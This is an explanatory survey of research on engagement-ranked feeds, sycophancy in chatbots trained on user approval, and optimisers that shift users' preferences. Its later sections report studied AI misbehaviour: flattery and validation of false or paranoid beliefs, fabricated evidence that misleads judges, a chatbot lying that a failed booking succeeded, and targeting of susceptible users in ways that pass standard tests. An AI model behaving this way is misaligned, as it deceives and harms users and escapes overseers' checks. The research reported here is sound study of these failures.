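*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

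The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | not given here |
| Partisanship | not applicable | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | not applicable | +0.24 |

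The ranking satisfied people slightly better overall and left them a little happier. But for political tweets, people slightly preferred the latest ones to the ranked ones. If ratings followed a normal distribution, a random political tweet from the latest ones would be rated above a random ranked one about 55% of the time. The difference in anger was much larger, with the ranked political tweet angrier about 70% of the time. Ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08).

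Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with engagement ranking. Together, the results suggest that people spend time on political tweets they would rather not see. But Milli and colleagues didn't record which tweets their participants engaged with, so they couldn't check this person by person. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares what people engage with to what those same people say they want. Its young adult participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts, then divided ten coins among the kinds of content they wanted. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. This definition is broad, since one coin out of ten may still express some interest.

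Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter had ranked highest.

However, the simulated feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also removed hostility towards the reader's own side but left about as much towards the other side. People got more of what they asked for, which included less disagreement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

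Twenty tweets is a very small pool, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with thousands to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and nobody used the simulated feed.

### Experiments on live feeds

The simplest way to test engagement ranking is to switch it off. When some users were given a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, those users also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, 70% more on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. The normal rankings included measures of quality as well as engagement, and the switch to a chronological feed removed both.

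In a seven-week experiment on X, engagement rose when people switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one, but switching the other way had no comparable effect (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, 2026). This may be because people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. A chronological feed can therefore reflect earlier ranking, which also complicates the baseline in the Twitter study.

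Other researchers have changed the ranking without the platforms' help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, using a language model to identify hostile political posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to one of these alternatives or to their normal feeds. The alternatives included promoting constructive posts and adding news from reliable sources.

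On average, the alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12 seconds. They increased use of X by 19 seconds, so X's own ranking did not maximise viewing time. Users' dislike of political opponents, relative to their own side, fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The drop came mainly from the feeds that added news or showed politicians and groups taking unexpected positions. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on experience. The team's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports that answers to a weekly question inside the feeds showed no effects either. The feeds were designed to reduce hostility rather than to please users, and the extension worked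 only on desktop computers, so the study provides little evidence about how satisfying a feed could be. But it shows that time spent and reported experience can move in opposite directions.

Meta has tested a ranking that aims more directly at what users say they want. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks some viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules predicted a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey was right 63.2% of the time, and Meta added its predictions to the ranking score.

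In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings came from people who had used the new ranking, so this is better evidence than a rise in predicted ratings. The test also shows that satisfying users better needn't reduce engagement. However, the survey didn't cover whether videos kept people up too late, which can happen even when a video matches someone's interests perfectly.

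### Why platforms still rely on behaviour

Surveys also have serious weaknesses. Few people answer them, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Platforms can predict the missing answers, but one platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

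Answers also depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking someone whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Researchers use such indirect questions partly because people may be reluctant to admit their own reactions. Someone may also ask for more science and less celebrity gossip because they want to be the kind of person who prefers science. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most posts pass. A company can also try out questions until it finds one that supports a decision it has already made.

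General satisfaction is even harder to use. When Facebook reworked its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by just 0.5%. Most ranking changes are smaller than that, so even a very large survey may not detect their effects.

Survey answers can also be poor predictors of what people do next. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested how well models could predict whether people would return to a video feed the next day. A model using past behaviour was right 78.0% of the time. Adding people's answers about whether a video was worth their time left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding answers about whether the video matched their interests raised it only to 78.2%, which wasn't a significant improvement. Adding answers about how likely they were to come back for similar posts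 raised accuracy to 83.0%.

We should expect a question about returning to predict returning. The other two questions may still have measured what they were meant to measure, since someone can find a video well worth their time and not return the next day because they are on holiday. Treating those questions as failures assumes that returning is the right test of what people want.

Meta then changed its live ranking to use predicted answers to the question about returning. Videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 76% got a bonus, and those below 38% got a penalty that grew as the chance fell. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, or about one extra visit in 3,300. Users marked videos as "not interested" 2.6% less often, so the change seems to have removed some unwanted videos.

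The best defence of behavioural data is that some actions, such as following an account or saving a post, are more deliberate than a tap. Workshop participants found these actions more useful for predicting whether users would stay. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that platforms care mainly about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to improve it.

Tracking behaviour over months can reveal problems that don't show up within days. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook tried the reverse, removing some of the quality measures from certain users' rankings. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both results fit the two-self model, in which a user's impulsive self prolongs a visit and their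 reflective self decides whether to return.

Retention is still a crude guide to what users want. In the worked example, the user kept opening the app as their utility fell from 5 to 0, and left only when visiting would have made them worse off. People also return for reasons that have little to do with the ranking, such as friends who post nowhere else.

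## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' approval?

Chatbot users leave behavioural traces too, but many chatbots also let them react to a reply with a thumbs-up or a heart. These reactions are deliberate judgements, so they should be a better guide to what users want than a tap on a headline. But people often like a reply because it agrees with them, so a chatbot trained to win approval can drift towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or usefulness.

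Suppose a seventy-year-old with the disease studied in the drug trial tells a chatbot that the new drug will cure them. An accurate reply would explain that the drug helped only patients under fifty, while a sycophantic one would share their excitement. Someone who hasn't read the trial can tell which reply is more pleasant but not which is right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. A chatbot can also flatter users by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong". A chatbot that assures them they didn't contradicts their words but protects their self-image.

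### How a slight lean towards agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a chatbot more agreeable. Training initially pushes the model towards endorsing the user's belief if, among the replies it would have written before this training, those that endorse the belief score higher on average than the rest. If they score lower, training initially pushes the model away from endorsement.

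A small bias in the feedback can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of the model's replies to the seventy-year-old endorse the mistake and the rest correct it, and annotators prefer the endorsing reply 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then scores endorsing replies higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Developers usually train a chatbot to raise its score without moving too far from the original model. If all endorsing replies have one score and all correcting replies another, this multiplies the odds of an endorsing reply by (0.55/0.45)^k, where k is the weight on the score relative to staying close:

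| Weight on the score, k | Replies that endorse the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The annotators are just as biased in the last row as in the first. This is a form of over-optimisation in which the reward model's error always favours the same kind of reply.

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty on the scores of agreeing replies. Here it would be 0.2 points, which would keep the share at 30%. To apply it, developers need a reliable way to recognise unwarranted agreement, or they will also penalise the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right.

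### Five chatbots in 2023

The best-known evidence for this mechanism is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when users said they liked it, and often repeated the mistake when users attributed a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. When users challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

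To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers used a language model to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, so they seem to like both truth and agreement, which is a problem when the user is wrong and a reply can't offer both.

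The researchers created that conflict using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the endorsement below a correction that also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

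This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, and people who hold the belief themselves may be less pleased by a correction.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. As training progressed, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from another model reduced how often the replies repeated mistakes or went along with wrong answers. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback can't have been its only source.

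### How much do people's preferences explain?

More recent measurements suggest that the general preference for agreement is weak and depends on who is judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade replies in three sets of human comparisons. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

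| Dataset | Who judged | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right.

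The 23.4% figure is the most worrying for anyone training on users' approval, because Chatbot Arena's voters were users judging replies to their own messages. But the two replies usually came from different models and may have differed in many other ways, so agreeableness may not be why voters preferred one.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual explanation more directly. They studied three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The models were trained first to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and finally on preferences. The researchers tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image.

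Every model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A later stage could have a larger effect. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

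This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't test what happens when developers train a popular chatbot on its own users' reactions. The example replies could also carry over the effects of earlier preference training, since developers sometimes use replies written by existing chatbots.

Taking people out of the loop doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small model for values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the judge was instructed to play those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect.

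Even without further training, information about the user can make a chatbot more sycophantic. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Including a previous conversation also raised inappropriate agreement, even when that conversation came from a different person.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o shows how these pressures can affect a product. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

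OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the rest.

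The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. The company launched the update because of the favourable results, and later said this decision was wrong.

The user test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces a model that flatters more, and that model then gets good ratings in the company's test. A larger test of the same kind would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

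OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try new versions early. In its first account of the problem, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which requires feedback collected after the conversation has ended.

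### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta ran a more controlled version of this experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can give a reply. Users gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

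Meta's developers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would earn a heart from users. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta observed in live tests. This is an impressive result for predicting users' reactions, but the developers hadn't directly optimised any of those versions for hearts, so it couldn't show how accurate the scores would remain if a chatbot were trained to raise them.

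The researchers next trained two new versions on a mixture of rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, and compared them with a baseline that had no reward for hearts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | 0 | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | 0 | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

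The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

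Other changes may have been welcome. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where many people want warmth. The researchers didn't measure whether the chatbot endorsed more false beliefs, so the study isn't direct evidence of sycophancy. According to the paper's introduction, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in its results.

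The 28% rise is also small in absolute terms: about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100, with more than 99.8% of replies still getting none. The training used reactions to a tiny share of the chatbot's replies to change it for everyone.

### More convincing without being more accurate

Approval is a particularly poor guide when people can't easily check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning with two different reward models. The model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

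After the chatbot was trained, people accepted 6 or 9 percentage points more of its answers, depending on the reward model, but it was right no more often. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The trained chatbot made up evidence or chose it selectively. Results were similar on a programming task, where people accepted 18 percentage points more of the incorrect programs.

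A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story experiment. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The training code also cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed in about 86–88% of cases. The model therefore had little chance of getting more reward by being right.

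The reviewers fixed both problems for one of the reward models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced both problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, and the older model or its answering without reasoning first may explain some of the rest. The reviewers didn't repeat the tests with people.

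Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that such cuts to the text are common in training software and that real judges often lack time to check a long document. This defence is reasonable for some systems, but the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice without mentioning these limits. The experiment is best read as evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge has enough information. Developers who give both of them the full text can expect better results.

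Many chatbot users are in a similar position to those judges. The seventy-year-old hasn't read the drug trial and can judge only by the reply. The reviewers distinguish annotators from users, and accept that optimising for users' feedback has caused misleading behaviour in real products.

### What users rated highly and what they regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the effects in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the potential for a conversation to give users false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values.

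About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. False beliefs most often came from Claude validating users' claims rather than inventing its own. In some conversations, users described ordinary events as proof that someone was spying on them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

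The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me".

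Part of that last difference comes from the method, because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify such cases, and people who regret what a chatbot helped them do are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations don't prove that people prefer disempowerment. People who ask for validation may rate more generously in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply to the same message.

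A reward model doesn't have to reproduce this pattern. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. Picking from more replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. Training on thumbs-ups alone might do worse, but the reward model still did little to discourage such replies.

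### Learning from complaints

If approval rewards flattery, developers might learn more from complaints. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that asking annotators which reply is better inevitably favours agreement, because agreement correlates with what they see as quality. The near-zero gap in Community Alignment is evidence that this isn't inevitable, but complaints may still contain information that praise doesn't.

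Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, built a training method around users' expressions of dissatisfaction. (The name is an acronym, unrelated to drift from what users want.) They used real conversations with ChatGPT, which a language model had labelled for satisfaction. In about 12% of them the user showed dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the chatbot or asking it to try again, and in only 5% the user showed satisfaction.

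For each complaint, the model being trained is given what the user objected to and an instruction to improve, and it writes a new reply. Training then makes the new reply more likely and the original less likely. The updated model writes the replies for the next round. Nobody checks that the new reply is better, so the method relies on the model's ability to use the complaint.

The smaller of two models improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark based on real users' requests. On AlpacaEval2, which compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Much of that gain seems to come from longer replies, since the win rate adjusted for length rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. The adjusted rate had already reached 42.1% after an initial round of training on 491 conversations in which a revised reply had satisfied the user.

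Wang and colleagues got their results on benchmarks that use language models as judges, and didn't measure sycophancy. Training on complaints could also teach a chatbot to flatter. If the seventy-year-old protests when told the drug won't help, the method would treat the accurate reply as the one to avoid. OpenAI's new reward had included thumbs-down ratings as well. Complaints are most useful when people can see that something is wrong, as when code won't run.

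### Are people who enjoy agreement getting what they want?

Someone could object that this isn't drift, because people like agreement and the chatbot supplies it, and that researchers who disapprove are putting their own preferences above those of users. Some users do know what they are getting. A TechRadar headline quotes one: "I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits". If that person is chatting for fun, a flattering chatbot may suit them well.

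Many others don't seem to realise that the chatbot is flattering them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described sycophantic chatbots as fair and honest, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. They may have wanted an impartial opinion and believed they had received one. If so, their approval is evidence that they liked the reply, but not that they wanted flattery.

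The consequences can also fall on other people, who don't rate the chatbot. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that chatbots in the same research were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's point of view. After getting advice about a conflict from a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise.

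PsyPost reports that this effect depended on whether the chatbot endorsed the user's actions, and that a more cheerful or more neutral tone made no difference. Developers may therefore be able to remove the unwarranted endorsement while keeping the warmth that people enjoy.

The regret that Sharma, McCain and colleagues found is stronger evidence against the objection, because those users themselves rejected what they had done with the chatbot's help. But most users who had acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret. Asking them for a rating later might change nothing unless they had learned the facts by then.

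The purpose of the conversation matters too. If the seventy-year-old only wants cheering up, the sycophantic reply may do so. If they are deciding whether to take the drug, they want to get better, so they need to know that it didn't help people their age.

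## Can an optimiser change what users want instead of serving it?

A chatbot that flatters the seventy-year-old exploits a wish they already have. An optimiser can also raise its score by giving people new wishes that are easier to satisfy.

Some tastes can bring a feed more clicks than others, because there is more material for them or because the people who have them click more often and more predictably. A system that earns reward over many interactions can therefore gain by moving users towards those tastes, even if it loses a few clicks along the way. It can learn to do this without any notion of taste, by detecting in its data that people who see certain stories this week click more next week.

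### Two weeks of news

Suppose a news app chooses stories for a reader with broad interests. The reader opens 5 in 10 stories from a varied selection, because the app can't predict what will appeal to them on a given day. At first, they open only 4 in 10 stories about miracle cures. But after a week of seeing only those stories, they come to like them and open 9 in 10.

| Clicks per 10 stories | Week 1 | Week 2 | Total |
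|---|---|---|---|
| Varied selection | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Miracle cures | 4 | 9 | 13 |

An optimiser that maximises clicks over both weeks shows miracle cures throughout, because it loses one click in the first week and gains four in the second. An optimiser that maximises clicks only one week ahead picks the varied selection, and the reader's taste never changes. Judged by the reader's original taste, two weeks of miracle cures are worth 8, and two weeks of the varied selection are worth 10.

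Looking only one step ahead isn't a reliable safeguard, though. If curiosity made the reader open 6 miracle-cure stories in the first week instead of 4, the short-sighted optimiser would also show them and change the reader's taste by accident. Planning ahead can even prevent some harm. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but leaves users disillusioned with the feed. A system with a longer horizon accounts for that later loss, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

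It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimises. In 2016, YouTube chose recommendations one at a time, scoring each by how much watching it was predicted to lead to over the whole session. If a system like this keeps retraining on the sessions its own recommendations produce, and its predictions are accurate enough, it eventually makes the same choices as a system that plans the whole session.

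Carroll and colleagues also proved a general result for a simple case with two possible tastes, where a change of taste is permanent. If changing the user's taste allows a higher long-run average reward than any strategy that leaves it alone, an optimiser that plans far enough ahead will always change it, because the later gains eventually exceed any initial loss.

### A recommender with simulated users

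*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this incentive on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes they expected the feed to satisfy.

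The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They then scored the items users chose against users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Tastes used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
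| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but users would have been slightly better off with no recommender, judged by their original tastes. It moved users away from where they started and gathered them in one part of the circle. The short-sighted recommender had a weaker version of the same effect.

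The last column shows a recommender that was also penalised in training when its choices scored badly by the other two sets of tastes. As we would expect, it scored much better by both. Engagement fell by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss.

They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-run optimiser would act on its incentive to change people. The results therefore show what such a system would do if users behaved as they do in the simulation, but not whether real users behave that way.

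### Which version of the user should count?

If a system can change what someone wants, "give users what they want" is no longer a complete instruction. Carroll and colleagues set out the problem formally in 2024. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and a single reward function scores the result. Their version adds θ, the person's current state of mind, which covers anything that affects their judgments, including beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The total over H steps is

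Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t from 0 to H − 1,

and the designer has to decide which θ to put in the formula.

Even in the news example, the result depends on which of the reader's tastes we judge by. The original taste favours the varied selection by 10 to 8, but the reader's taste at the time favours miracle cures by 13 to 10. Suppose the reader with the new taste would open only 2 in 10 stories from the varied selection. Judging both weeks by that taste, miracle cures win by 18 to 4.

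In the paper's example, Bob would initially give −100 to an AI that shows him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives +100 each time it shows him more. His scores add up to 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him if its horizon is three steps or more.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts:

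| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | It pays to turn users into people who give higher scores |
| The user at the end | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The user can get stuck with preferences they would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better preferences, and may still influence them badly |
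| The user at each moment, with a ban on influencing preferences | The AI may have to do nothing |
| The user now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the user could become | The AI can act only if all of them prefer that to inaction, which may be never |

Judging an optimiser by the user's starting preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet, which changes his mind about poetry, and then keeps him at it while he is miserable.

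The last rule in the table is the most cautious, but it sometimes permits influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. It must not influence Bob, because the original Bob objects.

One defence of adding up scores as the user gives them is that if the converted Bob really is happy, his earlier self shouldn't have a veto. One reply is that the sum assumes both Bobs use the same scale. As with Ana and Ben, who differed in how reliably they chose short or long summaries, we can't tell from the scores alone whether 100 means the same thing to each.

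Maximising the sum can also go against what every version of a person prefers. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both prefer to be left alone. But continued influence adds 20 points per step and leaving the person alone adds 5, so an AI that maximises the sum will keep influencing them.

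### Changes people are glad of

The rest of the news table would stay the same if we replaced the miracle cures with string quartets. A listener who knows only pop might dislike the quartets in the first week and love them in the second. Most of us would call that an education, and a music app that never played anything difficult would be a poor one. Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often because people go to them for that.

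Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has worked out, she is glad it nudged her. Her example has the same mathematical structure and scores as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the mathematics can allow the trainer and forbid the conspiracy theories.

The difference has to come from facts the model leaves out. The listener may have wanted to learn to like string quartets, whereas Bob never wanted to believe in conspiracies. The formalism cannot directly record wishes about how one's own wishes should change, a limitation Carroll and colleagues list.

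How the change happens also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences if the change reflects well-formed views, and may sometimes ignore one that doesn't, such as when the person overlooked some of the information in front of them. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. But speed is only a rough guide, because a good change can be fast, such as coming to love opera after one concert, and a bad one can be slow, such as growing bitter over years of reading a feed.

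Asking users for consent before trying to change what they want helps, but always requiring it would rule out a lot of good influence, because people can't always ask for a taste they don't yet know they could have.

### Chatbots that learned whom to target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for unwanted influence by chatbots on users. They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to write more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down. Language models played all the users and supplied the ratings.

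In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, the booking tool failed, and users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to pretend that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of travelling instead, which would leave them no reason to complain about the booking. It asked questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but did more to steer users away from booking.

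In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. This result depends heavily on how the simulation was designed, because users who went ahead had a good experience and could then give higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

A chatbot can learn to target susceptible users even when they are rare. In one experiment with therapy-style conversations, 98% of the simulated users rewarded good advice, while 2% rewarded encouragement of things like drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and went on giving the others appropriate advice, because encouraging everyone would have reduced its reward from the 98%. It told the two groups apart using a description of each user's character, which implied that the susceptible users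 were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

This targeting would be easy to miss, because the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The susceptible users already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the experiment shows a system finding people it can exploit rather than changing what they want. The booking and smoking settings are closer to changing people's minds.

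None of this required long-term planning, since the chatbot's training covered only one or two turns of conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

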